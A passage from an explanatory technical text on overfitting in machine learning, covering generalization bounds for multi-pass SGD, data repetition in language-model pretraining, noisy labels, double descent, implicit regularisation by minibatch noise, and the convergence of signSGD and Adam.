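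The missing direction has the same role as the winner in a list of noisy estimates, because it is the one with the favourable error among more than 2ⁿ candidates. SGD finds it without comparing candidates, and the result is both inflation and lost performance. But the problem is artificial, since it needs more than 500 parameters per example, a loss with kinks, and gradients arranged to exploit those kinks. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open what happens in general when the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually.

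### When extra passes are harmless or helpful

A *strongly convex* loss curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola, as the hill in the one-parameter problem does when turned upside down. For smooth losses of this kind, *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* (2026) gives an excess true loss of order 1/t + 1/√(tn) + 1/n after t steps with a shrinking learning rate. After one pass, t equals n and all three terms are 1/n. More passes shrink the first two terms but not the third, so they do no harm but cannot improve the rate.

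If the loss is convex and smooth but not strongly convex, the learning rate has to be lower for longer runs. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) studies SGD with momentum, where each step carries over part of the previous one. It proves an excess true loss of order √(L*/n) for any number of passes, where L* is the lowest achievable true loss. The learning rate in this result is inversely proportional to the number of steps, so a longer run does not move proportionally further.

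Extra passes can even improve the rate. *Why Does Multi-Epoch Training Help?* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2021) studies squared errors under a condition that allows non-convex losses but requires a steep gradient wherever the true loss is well above its minimum. The excess true loss falls from about 1/n after one pass to about 1/n² after n passes. The analysis assumes that the best parameters have zero true loss, meaning they predict every answer exactly. The training answers then contain no errors for later passes to fit, so the result is weak evidence about noisy data.

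Kale and colleagues offer a safeguard that does not depend on such assumptions. Their variant of multi-pass SGD uses held-out examples to judge the later passes. In the worst case it matches the single-pass guarantee, and on some problems it does far better.

### A limit that covers both argmax and SGD

These results differ because the final parameters depend on the training examples to different degrees. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, turn that dependence into a limit on inflation. Suppose an analyst has N estimates, whose errors have standard deviation s and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and reports one of them. Whatever rule the analyst uses to choose, average inflation is at most

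s√(2I),

where I is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the analyst chose in advance, and with N options it cannot exceed ln N. Inflation is therefore at most s√(2 ln N).

For normal errors, a short calculation gives the same limit. Let M be the largest of the N errors, and let λ be any positive number. Then exp(λM) is at most the sum of exp(λe) over all the errors e, and each term of that sum has mean exp(λ²s²/2). Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, λE[M] ≤ ln N + λ²s²/2. Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(2 ln N)/s gives E[M] ≤ s√(2 ln N).

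An argmax over equally good options comes close to this limit when N is large. With s = 1, the limit is 2.1 and actual inflation is 1.5 for ten options, compared with 5.3 and 4.9 for a million. Other rules depend less on the errors, which lowers the limit. For example, the limit for a thousand options falls from 3.7 to 3.0 if we pick at random from the top ten instead of taking the argmax.

*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) extends the result to any algorithm that turns a training set into parameters. The average gap between true and training loss is at most √(2σ²I/n), where σ describes the spread of the loss on a single example and I is now the mutual information between the training set and the final parameters. The average loss over n examples has a spread of s = σ/√n, so the bound is again s√(2I). If training can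 end at only N different settings, the bound is at most s√(2 ln N), whether the algorithm compares all the settings or reaches one of them by gradient steps. SGD therefore improves on the argmax only if its result depends less on the errors, not merely because it doesn't compare candidates.

The possible settings of continuous parameters can be counted by rounding them. Xu and Raginsky show that d parameters confined to a ball of radius B, rounded to a distance of 1/√n, give I ≤ d ln(2B√(dn)). With a loss between 0 and 1, B = 1 and 10,000 examples, inflation is at most 0.06 for ten parameters and 0.66 for a thousand. For ten thousand parameters the bound is above 1, the largest inflation possible, so it is uninformative for large neural networks, which have billions.

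Strong dependence on the data does not guarantee large inflation either. In the one-parameter problem with persistent error, ε can be recovered exactly from the final θ, so the mutual information is infinite, but inflation is only s²/h. Koren and colleagues add that no known bound of this kind explains why one-pass SGD performs well on new data in their examples, and that only the online-to-batch argument does.

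### Repeated text in language-model pretraining

Language models are a practical test because developers are running short of new text. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of documents, and it traditionally makes about one pass over them. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows by only 3%. When developers repeat the text, the sampling error from the documents they happened to collect persists from one pass to the next.

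A second pass did little harm when Chai and Xiong (2026, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*) trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on web text. A repeated token in that pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. In runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, counting repeats, the average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes. In runs with 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes.

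After enough passes over the same text, the loss on held-out text starts to rise. With a fixed set of one billion tokens, Chai and Xiong found the lowest held-out loss after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters, but after fewer than four for one with 2 billion. For models with 59 million parameters or fewer, the loss showed no clear rise within 64 passes. When they increased the amount of unique text in proportion to model size, the best number of passes on web text stayed near four for all sizes from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

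One formula accounts for most of this pattern. Compared with training on the same number of new tokens, R passes raised held-out loss almost in proportion to

(R − 1) × parameters / unique tokens.

The quadratic problem had a similar ratio of parameters to examples, but its passes did not each add a penalty. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted a penalty of the same form to hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters. An older and widely used formula treats repeated tokens as new data of declining value, so it can predict that further passes become useless, but not that they do the damage both papers observed.

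Other experiments agree that the rise comes sooner or later:

- In a 100-pass run with very little text for the model's size, *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) recorded the lowest held-out loss at pass 16. The loss then rose for the rest of the run and ended well above its level after one pass.
- *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) covers 24,000 runs with models that generate text by gradually removing noise instead of writing from left to right. Held-out loss eventually rose at every model size and with every amount of data, but later when there was more unique text.
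- *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) tested datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens for 100 passes each, and found that larger ones tolerated more repetition.

The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text and the order of the repeats. Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on each of seven kinds of text. After 16 passes, held-out loss on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while on books it had not risen. In another test, they repeated each portion of the data several times in a row before moving on to the next. This raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing the repeats out, yet it almost eliminated inflation, the gap between the loss on training text and on new text. Someone who looked only at that gap would have preferred the worse schedule.

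Developers can postpone the damage by limiting how closely the parameters fit the data, usually with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times the standard strength cut the repetition penalty by about 70%. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their turning points probably come earlier than they would with strong weight decay.

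Kim and colleagues studied an extreme case, with only 200 million tokens and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Under standard settings, the largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters, even after they tuned the number of passes. When they also tuned weight decay, held-out loss fell steadily as model size increased. The larger models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay, and the best runs used 8 to 16 passes. Averaging the predictions of three separately trained models with 300 million parameters each lowered the loss below the level they projected for a single model of unlimited size. A large group of such models did best with more passes and less weight decay than a single model, because each model overfitted more but the average of their predictions was better.

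## Neural networks trained on wrong labels

Many datasets contain wrong labels because annotators made mistakes or labeling programs produced errors. A wrong label stays the same on every pass through the data, so it is a persistent error.

For a classifier, the reported score is the share of training labels it matches, and the true score is its accuracy on new examples with correct labels. If 20% of the training labels are wrong, a perfect classifier matches only 80% of the training labels. A network with a training accuracy above 80% must have matched some wrong labels, and one that reaches 100% has matched all the wrong labels.

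### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave random labels to all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They kept the same random labels on every pass and left the training settings unchanged. A network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on these labels and 9.78% on test images, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels and no regularisation, the same network scored 100% in training and 85.75% on the test. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, another network matched 95.20% of the random labels and scored 0.11% on the test.

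The reported score on CIFAR-10 was 100% whether the labels were true or random, but inflation rose from 14 points with true labels to 90 with random ones. This ruled out a popular explanation of why large networks predict well, which is that training can produce only simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if this were true, random labels would have left a high training error. The result depends on the labels staying fixed. If the network were given new random labels on every pass, there would be nothing to memorise, and accuracy on the next pass would stay near 10%.

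Test accuracy fell by 76 points, but fitting the errors caused none of that loss, because random labels contain no information about the images and no learner could have done better than guessing. Measuring the harm from fitting itself requires datasets where only some labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on such datasets. The networks again matched every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

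### Shared patterns come first

Networks usually learn what many examples have in common before they memorise individual wrong labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starts. On real data, it got many examples right every time and others wrong every time. On random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. When they randomised 20% to 80% of the labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of the training labels, and then fell.

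In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and tracked the network's predictions for the mislabelled images. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of these images, even though the training score penalised this. Later it switched to predicting the wrong labels.

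The gradient explains this order. Each example pulls on the parameters in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. Suppose there are two classes and 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong. An untrained network gives both classes a probability of 0.5, so every example pulls with strength 0.5. The 800 correct labels pull with a total strength of 400 on a feature that all images of a class share, and the 200 wrong labels pull the other way with a total strength of 100, so the network learns the true pattern.

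The two sides balance when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.8, because 800 × 0.2 = 200 × 0.8. After that, the network can improve its training score only by using features peculiar to single examples. Each wrong label then pulls with strength 0.8 and each correct one with strength 0.2, so the wrong labels drive most of the remaining training. The effect does not require a deep network. Liu and colleagues prove that a linear model goes through the same two stages when its data form two tight clusters in nearly as many dimensions as there are examples.

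### When early stopping works

If a network learns the true pattern first, stopping training at the right moment keeps that pattern and avoids most of the errors. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) measured how much this matters by training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes after replacing some labels with a random draw from all ten classes. The draw sometimes returns the true label, so replacing 50% makes 45% wrong. The last column of the table gives the final accuracy of the paper's own method for noisy labels.

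| Labels replaced | Ordinary training, best pass | Ordinary training, final | DivideMix, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.8% | 82.7% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 79.4% | 57.9% | 94.4% |
| 80% | 62.9% | 26.1% | 92.9% |
| 90% | 42.7% | 16.8% | 75.4% |

At 50% noise, accuracy was 21.5 points lower at the end of training than at the best pass. The best pass's score is inflated because it is the maximum of 300 test scores, but with 10,000 test images the inflation is less than two points by the bound s√(2 ln N). The drop also depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy with 20% noise fell only from 62.0% at the best pass to 61.8% at the end.

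Held-out labels with random errors can still be used to decide when to stop training. If each held-out label has a 20% chance of being replaced by one of the nine wrong classes at random, a classifier with 90% true accuracy scores about 72%. The expected score rises linearly with true accuracy, so the pass through the training data that gives the most accurate classifier also has the highest expected score. This fails if the held-out labels share systematic errors with the training labels, because a model can then score higher by reproducing those errors.

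Early stopping works less well when the wrong labels form a pattern. Li and colleagues also changed labels to similar classes, such as deer to horse, at a 40% noise rate, and the network began to overfit within the first ten passes. Human errors are also partly systematic, because people mislabel ambiguous images more often than clear ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared human errors on the CIFAR images with random errors at the same rate and found the human errors harder to learn from.

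Stopping early can also prevent the network from learning some correct examples. An unusual image with a correct label shares few features with other images, so the network learns it late, at about the time it memorises wrong labels. Early stopping therefore helps less, or not at all, when few labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues found no gain from early stopping on CIFAR-10 with its original labels, but on ImageNet without regularisation, it would have raised accuracy from 59.80% to 63.16%.

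### Double descent

Some networks recover if training continues. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 passes, with up to 20% of the labels wrong. As width increased, error on new images fell, rose to a peak, and fell again. The peak came near the smallest width that could fit almost all the training labels. More label noise made the peak higher and moved it towards wider networks.

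The same thing happened during the training of a single large network. Its error fell, rose as the network came close to fitting every label, and then fell again. With 10% label noise, the second low point was sometimes below the first, and in those cases stopping at the first would have kept the worse model. For medium-sized networks that could barely fit the labels, the error did not fall a second time, and early stopping was best.

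Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that at the peak, effectively only one parameter setting fits the data, and fitting the wrong labels distorts its predictions everywhere. A larger network has many settings that fit, and SGD can find one that fits the wrong labels while still predicting well elsewhere.

The error caused by fitting noise can be calculated exactly for linear regression. Suppose we have n = 100 examples, the input features are independent standard normal variables, and the answers are pure noise with variance 1. The best predictor always predicts zero, and its expected squared error on new data is 1. Gradient descent starting from zero converges to the smallest parameters that minimise training error. With d parameters, its expected squared error on new data is 1 + d/(n − d − 1) if d is below n − 1, and 1 + n/(d − n − 1) if d is above n + 1.

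| Parameters | Training error | Error on new data | Inflation | Lost performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 | 1.52 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 11.0 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 0 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 0 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

The error does not fall before the peak because this example contains nothing to learn. With 10,000 parameters, the model fits the noise perfectly, so its reported error is too low by 1.01, but it predicts almost as well as the best possible model. With 10 parameters, the reported error is much closer to the true error, but the model predicts worse. In the earlier quadratic problem, inflation and lost performance both grew with the number of parameters because every parameter had its own noisy hill. Here, adding parameters spreads the same hundred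 errors over more of them, so each parameter moves less.

Double descent matters less in practice than one might expect from these numbers. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the effect generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because early stopping tends to remove it.

### Benign overfitting

Statisticians call it benign overfitting when a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts almost as well as possible. The last row of the table is an easy example because there was no true pattern to preserve. If a true pattern were spread evenly over all 10,000 parameters, the fitted model would recover only 1% of each coefficient on average. Overfitting in linear regression is benign when the pattern lies in a few strong directions, which the data determine accurately, and the noise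 can spread over many weak ones.

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved a similar result for two-layer networks trained by gradient descent. Their result requires well-separated classes but allows an adversary to corrupt a constant fraction of the labels. The network reaches zero training error and still has the best test error that any method can guarantee. However, *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all such results for networks require many more input dimensions than examples, which is often unrealistic.

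Ordinary networks are usually somewhere in between. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) calls overfitting "tempered" when the extra error it causes stays limited but above zero, however much data one adds. For example, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example matches every training label. If 20% of those labels are wrong at random, it is wrong on about 20% of new examples, even when the classes are easy to tell apart. The error of the networks trained in that paper also grew with the noise and did not vanish with more data. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) found that wrong labels in CIFAR-10 harmed standard networks, but harmed wider ones less.

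Part of the reason seems to be that, in a large network, a wrong label mainly affects predictions for similar images. In networks trained with 20% noisy labels, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found that the second fall in error came from a better fit to correctly labelled images, while predictions close to the mislabelled ones stayed poor. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) guessed the true labels of mislabelled images from their nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. The guesses were correct up to about 60% of the time in small networks, less often near the peak in test error, and about 60% of the time again in large networks. The large networks had fit the wrong labels but still represented many of the mislabelled images like others of their true class.

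### How much of the damage is the curse

Wrong labels can lower true performance in two ways. A learner may fit its parameters to the errors, which is the selection on error that the optimizer's curse describes. Wrong labels also contain less information than correct ones, which hurts every learner.

If two classes are coded as +1 and −1 and a fraction η of the labels is flipped at random, the average label for a +1 example falls from 1 to 1 − 2η. Detecting a signal that is k times weaker takes about k² times as many examples, so D noisy examples carry about as much information as D(1 − 2η)² correct ones. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) derives the same factor from a corrected loss function. By this estimate, 10,000 noisy examples are equivalent to 3,600 correct ones when 20% of labels are flipped, 400 at 40%, and none at 50%.

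The results of Li and colleagues suggest that selection on error causes most of the damage at moderate noise levels. Their method, DivideMix, identifies examples with a high loss, discards their labels and keeps the images as unlabelled data. Raising the noise from 20% to 50% lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points, compared with 24.8 for ordinary training. The information needed for high accuracy was still in the data, but ordinary training lost it by fitting the wrong labels. At 90% noise, even DivideMix's accuracy fell to 75.4%, and missing information probably explains much of that drop.

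Systematic label errors, unlike random ones, mislead any learner that fits the labels as given. If annotators label every wolf as a dog, more data and earlier stopping do not help.

### Wrong answers in language-model training

In the strongest recent result on large models, wrong answers were nearly as useful for training as right ones. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They fine-tuned several models on either the 22,222 solutions with correct final answers or the 25,778 with incorrect ones. On mathematics tests, the models trained only on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones.

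Even on the training problems, the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after training on incorrect solutions, so these models had not simply memorised the wrong answers. Correct solutions raised it to 36.4%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learned how to reason step by step. A solution with a wrong final answer may contain many sound steps, so these data held much less misinformation than a set of flipped labels. Correctness mattered a little more in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), where a model with 14 billion parameters learned from a weaker one and scored 53.53% with correct solutions and 50.28% with incorrect ones.

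Wrong labels harm fine-tuning much more when the label is the whole answer. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative. Qwen2, with half a billion parameters, was 70.0% accurate before fine-tuning. Afterward, its accuracy was 94.4% with clean labels, 90.7% with 20% of the labels flipped, 81.6% with 30% and 57.7% with 40%. A model that ignored the labels would have stayed at 70.0%, so missing information cannot explain why Qwen2 ended 12 points lower at 40% noise. It must have lost those points by fitting the wrong labels. Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, still reached 85.1% at that noise level.

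A capable model can also lose accuracy when a small share of its training data is wrong. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, which was already nearly perfect on the tasks, and found that accuracy dropped sharply when only 10% of the training data was incorrect. This may be because the incorrect answers shared features that the model could learn and apply to new questions.

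Fitting wrong labels does not always erase what a language model has learned. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained small models on four-digit addition with some wrong sums. The models memorised the wrong sums but kept the general method of adding, and even used it to recall them. However, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, found that long fine-tuning could make a model assign much lower probabilities to the reference answers and become less robust to unfamiliar inputs, while leaving its test accuracy intact.

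In pretraining, a model sees most text about once, so random errors act more like noise drawn fresh at each step. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) inserted random tokens into clean text for models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. The noise sometimes made training diverge, and the risk depended on the type and amount of noise and on model size. Divergence hurts performance but doesn't make the model look better than it is, because the failure is visible in the training loss.

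## Minibatch noise, step size and Adam

SGD estimates each gradient from a small part of the training set, so its gradients are noisy even when every label is correct. This noise averages to zero at any one parameter setting, but over many steps it moves training towards some settings rather than others. Popular optimisers such as Adam also transform each gradient before using it, which can turn an unbiased gradient estimate into a biased step.

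### Learning rate and batch size

Minibatch noise is the difference between a minibatch's gradient and the gradient of the whole training set. Grosse notes that the variance of this noise is inversely proportional to the batch size B. So if gradients from single examples have variance σ², the noise has variance σ²/B.

The effect of this noise on a run depends roughly on η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. For example, over 64 examples, a run with B = 32 and η = 0.1 takes two steps, and a run with B = 64 and η = 0.2 takes one. Both move by about 0.2 times the average gradient. The noise adds a variance of 0.000625σ² in both runs, calculated as 2 × 0.1² × σ²/32 for the first and 0.2² × σ²/64 for the second.

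This calculation assumes that the gradient barely changes between the two steps, which is false at high learning rates. In the one-parameter problem, any rate above 2/h makes the parameter diverge, however large the batch. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, for example, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) used a rate of 0.1 with batches of 128 for their standard image classifier. The rule would give a rate of 39 for a single batch of all 50,000 training images, but rates between 0.4 and 1.6 worked well in practice.

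Larger batches reduce the number of training steps needed only up to a point. Grosse describes a small-batch regime, where noise limits progress and doubling the batch size halves the number of steps, and a large-batch regime, where curvature limits progress and extra examples no longer help.

The noise also changes during training. For linear regression, Grosse splits the variance of the noise into one part due to errors in the labels and another due to the model's remaining mistakes. If the model fits every example exactly, every minibatch gradient is zero and the noise disappears.

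### The drift caused by finite steps

Minibatch noise averages zero at a fixed point, but the parameters move between one minibatch and the next. Suppose the training set consists of two minibatches with gradients g₁ and g₂ at the starting point. After a step on the first, the second gradient is no longer g₂ but approximately g₂ − ηH₂g₁, where H₂ is the matrix of curvatures of the second minibatch's loss. The two steps together move the parameters by

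−η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁.

In the opposite order, the last term is η²H₁g₂. If both orders are equally likely, the last term averages ½η²∇(g₁·g₂). On average, it moves the parameters towards values where the two gradients are more closely aligned, so that a step on one minibatch also helps the other.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend this calculation to m minibatches. They show that after one pass, the average result of SGD is close to what infinitely small steps would reach on a modified loss,

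L(w) + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ(w)‖²,

where L is the training loss and Lₖ is the loss on minibatch k. The second term is an implicit penalty on large minibatch gradients. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) had already derived the corresponding penalty for gradient descent on the full training set.

The penalty, averaged over all ways of dividing the data into small minibatches, is η/4 times the squared length of the full gradient plus η/(4B) times tr(Σ), the sum of the variances of single-example gradients. Only the second term depends on η/B, so η/B no longer determines the penalty when batches are very large.

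The second part is exactly a quarter of η·tr(Σ)/B, the inflation that Roberts calculated for a batch the optimiser has just used. The drift therefore moves the parameters towards values where a single step causes less inflation, which is the opposite of selecting for lucky errors. But it doesn't stop a network from memorising wrong labels, because the penalty is zero whenever the network fits every label exactly, including the wrong ones.

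Smith and colleagues tested the theory by training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images. Without the explicit penalty, the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy was 16 times the rate that gave the best training accuracy. When they added the penalty to the loss, the same rate was best for both. This suggests that much of the benefit of a high learning rate comes from the penalty.

In another test, they took n consecutive steps on each minibatch before moving on to the next. A popular explanation for SGD's success is the amount of random movement. Making each step n times smaller would keep that amount about the same but make the penalty n times smaller. Best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per minibatch to 88.8% with 16, even though the second run made 16 times as many updates.

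The derivation is less reliable than the experiments because it requires the learning rate times the number of minibatches per pass to be small. In the first experiment, which used 50,000 images and batches of 32, this product is about 24 at the best learning rate, 1/64. Smith and colleagues call the approximation extreme and say that higher-order effects may matter at practical learning rates.

### Label noise and flat minima

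Large networks can fit their training labels in many ways, so the parameter settings with zero training loss form connected valleys. Ordinary minibatch noise vanishes on the valley floor, but fresh errors in the labels keep the parameters drifting in a consistent direction.

A model with two parameters, a and b, predicts ab for a single example whose label is 1. Its loss is ½(ab − 1)², so every pair on the curve ab = 1 fits perfectly. The curvature of the loss perpendicular to this curve is a² + b², which is 2 at a = b = 1 and about 16 at a = 4, b = ¼. Ordinary gradient descent started at the second pair never moves, because the gradient there is zero.

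If the label also has a fresh error of +0.5 or −0.5 at every step, each step changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra, where r is the prediction minus the noisy label. Squaring and subtracting shows that the step multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r². The average of r² is at least 0.25, so with η = 0.05 the average imbalance at least halves every 1,100 steps or so. The parameters drift along the valley towards its flattest point, a = b = 1. The prediction keeps fluctuating around 1, by roughly 0.4 at first and about 0.1 at the end.

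Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) proved a general version in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*. When a run starts close to a perfect fit, label noise with variance σ² acts like a penalty on the curvature of the training loss, with strength ησ²/B. At low learning rates, the penalised quantity is a quarter of the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Higher learning rates penalise the most sharply curved directions more heavily. Momentum strengthens the penalty, by a factor of ten at the common setting of 0.9.

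Damian and colleagues then started from two networks that matched every CIFAR-10 training label but did badly on new images. One had been trained on the full dataset at each step and had a test accuracy of 76%. The other had first memorised random labels and had a test accuracy of 48%. They continued training both networks while flipping each label with probability 0.2, independently at every step. The first network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within one percentage point of it.

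In the previous section, fixed wrong labels at similar rates lowered test accuracy because the networks memorised them. Here the errors changed at every step, so the networks could not memorise them. Both networks already had perfect training scores, and the noise moved them to parameter settings with higher test accuracy. This bias toward certain solutions reduced the inflation in their training scores.

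Flatter minima are not always better, though. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) note in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* that rescaling a network's parameters can change standard measures of sharpness without changing the network's outputs. They add that the evidence for measures designed to avoid this problem is mixed.

### Training without minibatch noise

If minibatch noise helps only by penalising some solutions, an explicit penalty should be able to replace it. Geiping and colleagues tested this by training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 using the full training set's gradient at every step. Each row from the third onwards includes the changes in the rows above it.

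| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, 300 passes | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training and a new rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The explicit penalty was the one Smith and colleagues derived. Longer training and clipping closed 18 of the 20 percentage points between full-batch training and SGD, so most of the original gap came from poor optimisation. The penalty and the higher learning rate together closed only the last two points. Adding the penalty to SGD changed its accuracy little, to 95.81%, as expected if SGD already applies it implicitly.

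These runs still used random crops and flips of the images. Geiping and colleagues also removed this randomness by creating ten altered versions of the dataset in advance and training on all of them at every step. Accuracy was 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images. Adding random noise to the full gradient did not close the gap.

The results come from image classifiers, and the equivalence does not hold for every problem. Kale and colleagues constructed a problem with a convex true loss where gradient descent on all n training examples cannot reduce the excess true loss below about n^(−5/12), ignoring logarithmic factors. This limit holds for any learning rate and number of steps, while one pass of SGD reaches the usual n^(−1/2). Their earlier result that no penalty fixed in advance can always match SGD is compatible with Geiping's experiments, because the gradient penalty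 depends on the training data.

### Steps that use only the sign

The effects so far arise from unbiased gradients, but some optimisers change the gradient in a way that biases each step. The simplest, signSGD, moves every parameter by a fixed amount γ and uses the gradient only to decide the direction.

Suppose a loss has a gradient of +11 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. The mean gradient is 1.1 − 0.9 = +0.2, so the parameter should decrease, and SGD does decrease it on average. SignSGD ignores the gradient's size and uses only its sign, which averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. With step size γ, it therefore increases the parameter on average and raises the true loss by an average of 0.16γ per step.

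*Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example with gradients of +4 and −1. The problem requires skewed noise. If the noise is symmetric around the true gradient, the sign is right at least as often as it is wrong. *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* (2025) describes two earlier convergence proofs, one that assumes symmetric noise with a single peak and one that uses larger batches for longer training runs.

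Averaging over a large enough batch before taking the sign solves the problem, but a larger batch is not always more accurate. In the example with gradients of +11 and −1, the average over a batch of 10 has the correct sign 65% of the time, because one large gradient outweighs nine small ones. A batch of 13 needs two large gradients, so its sign is correct only 38% of the time. The sign is correct 68% of the time with a batch of 100 and 96% with a batch of 1,000.

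Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy called *error feedback*. The optimiser stores the difference between the step given by the gradient and the step it took, then adds this difference to the next gradient step. They also scale each step by the average size of the gradient's components. They prove that, with these changes, the method converges at the same rate as SGD.

### Why Adam usually goes the right way

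Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

Adam then subtracts ηm/√v from the parameter, with a small constant added to the denominator. If β₁ and β₂ are both zero, m/√v is g/|g|, and Adam becomes signSGD. The defaults are usually β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m averages over roughly the last ten steps and v over roughly the last thousand.

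The long average in v protects Adam in the example with gradients of +11 and −1. Setting β₁ = 0 simplifies the arithmetic. With β₂ = 0.999, v stays near the mean of g², which is 13. A gradient of +11 then gives a step of about 3.0η in the right direction, and a gradient of −1 gives about 0.28η in the wrong one. The average step is 0.05η in the right direction. With β₂ = 0.9, the average step goes in the wrong direction, because each large gradient raises v enough to shrink its own step considerably, and v falls again before most of the small gradients arrive.

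The same failure can occur without any randomness, for example when the gradients repeat the sequence +3, −1, −1, which sums to +1. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, the three steps settle at about 1.05η in the right direction, then 0.76η and 0.97η in the wrong one, so the parameter moves about 0.68η the wrong way in each cycle. Reddi and colleagues used simple convex problems of this kind in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019) to prove that Adam can fail to converge.

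The proposed fix, AMSGrad, divides by the largest v so far instead of the current one, so the effective learning rate never rises between large gradients. The maximum of these noisy estimates is too high on average, as in the optimizer's curse. But v estimates gradient size, so the error only shortens the steps and doesn't inflate the model's score.

Later work explains why Adam is nevertheless reliable in practice. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) proves that Adam converges on a given problem if β₂ is above a threshold, which is higher for smaller batches, and that it can diverge if β₂ is too low. An earlier version, *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022), shows that when gradient noise persists at the optimum, Adam may settle only in a region around it. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) constructs, for fixed β₁ and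 β₂, a problem on which Adam fails even though all gradients are bounded. This doesn't contradict the convergence proof, which lets the user choose β₂ for the given problem, because the counterexample is constructed after β₂ is fixed.

### Clipping under skewed noise

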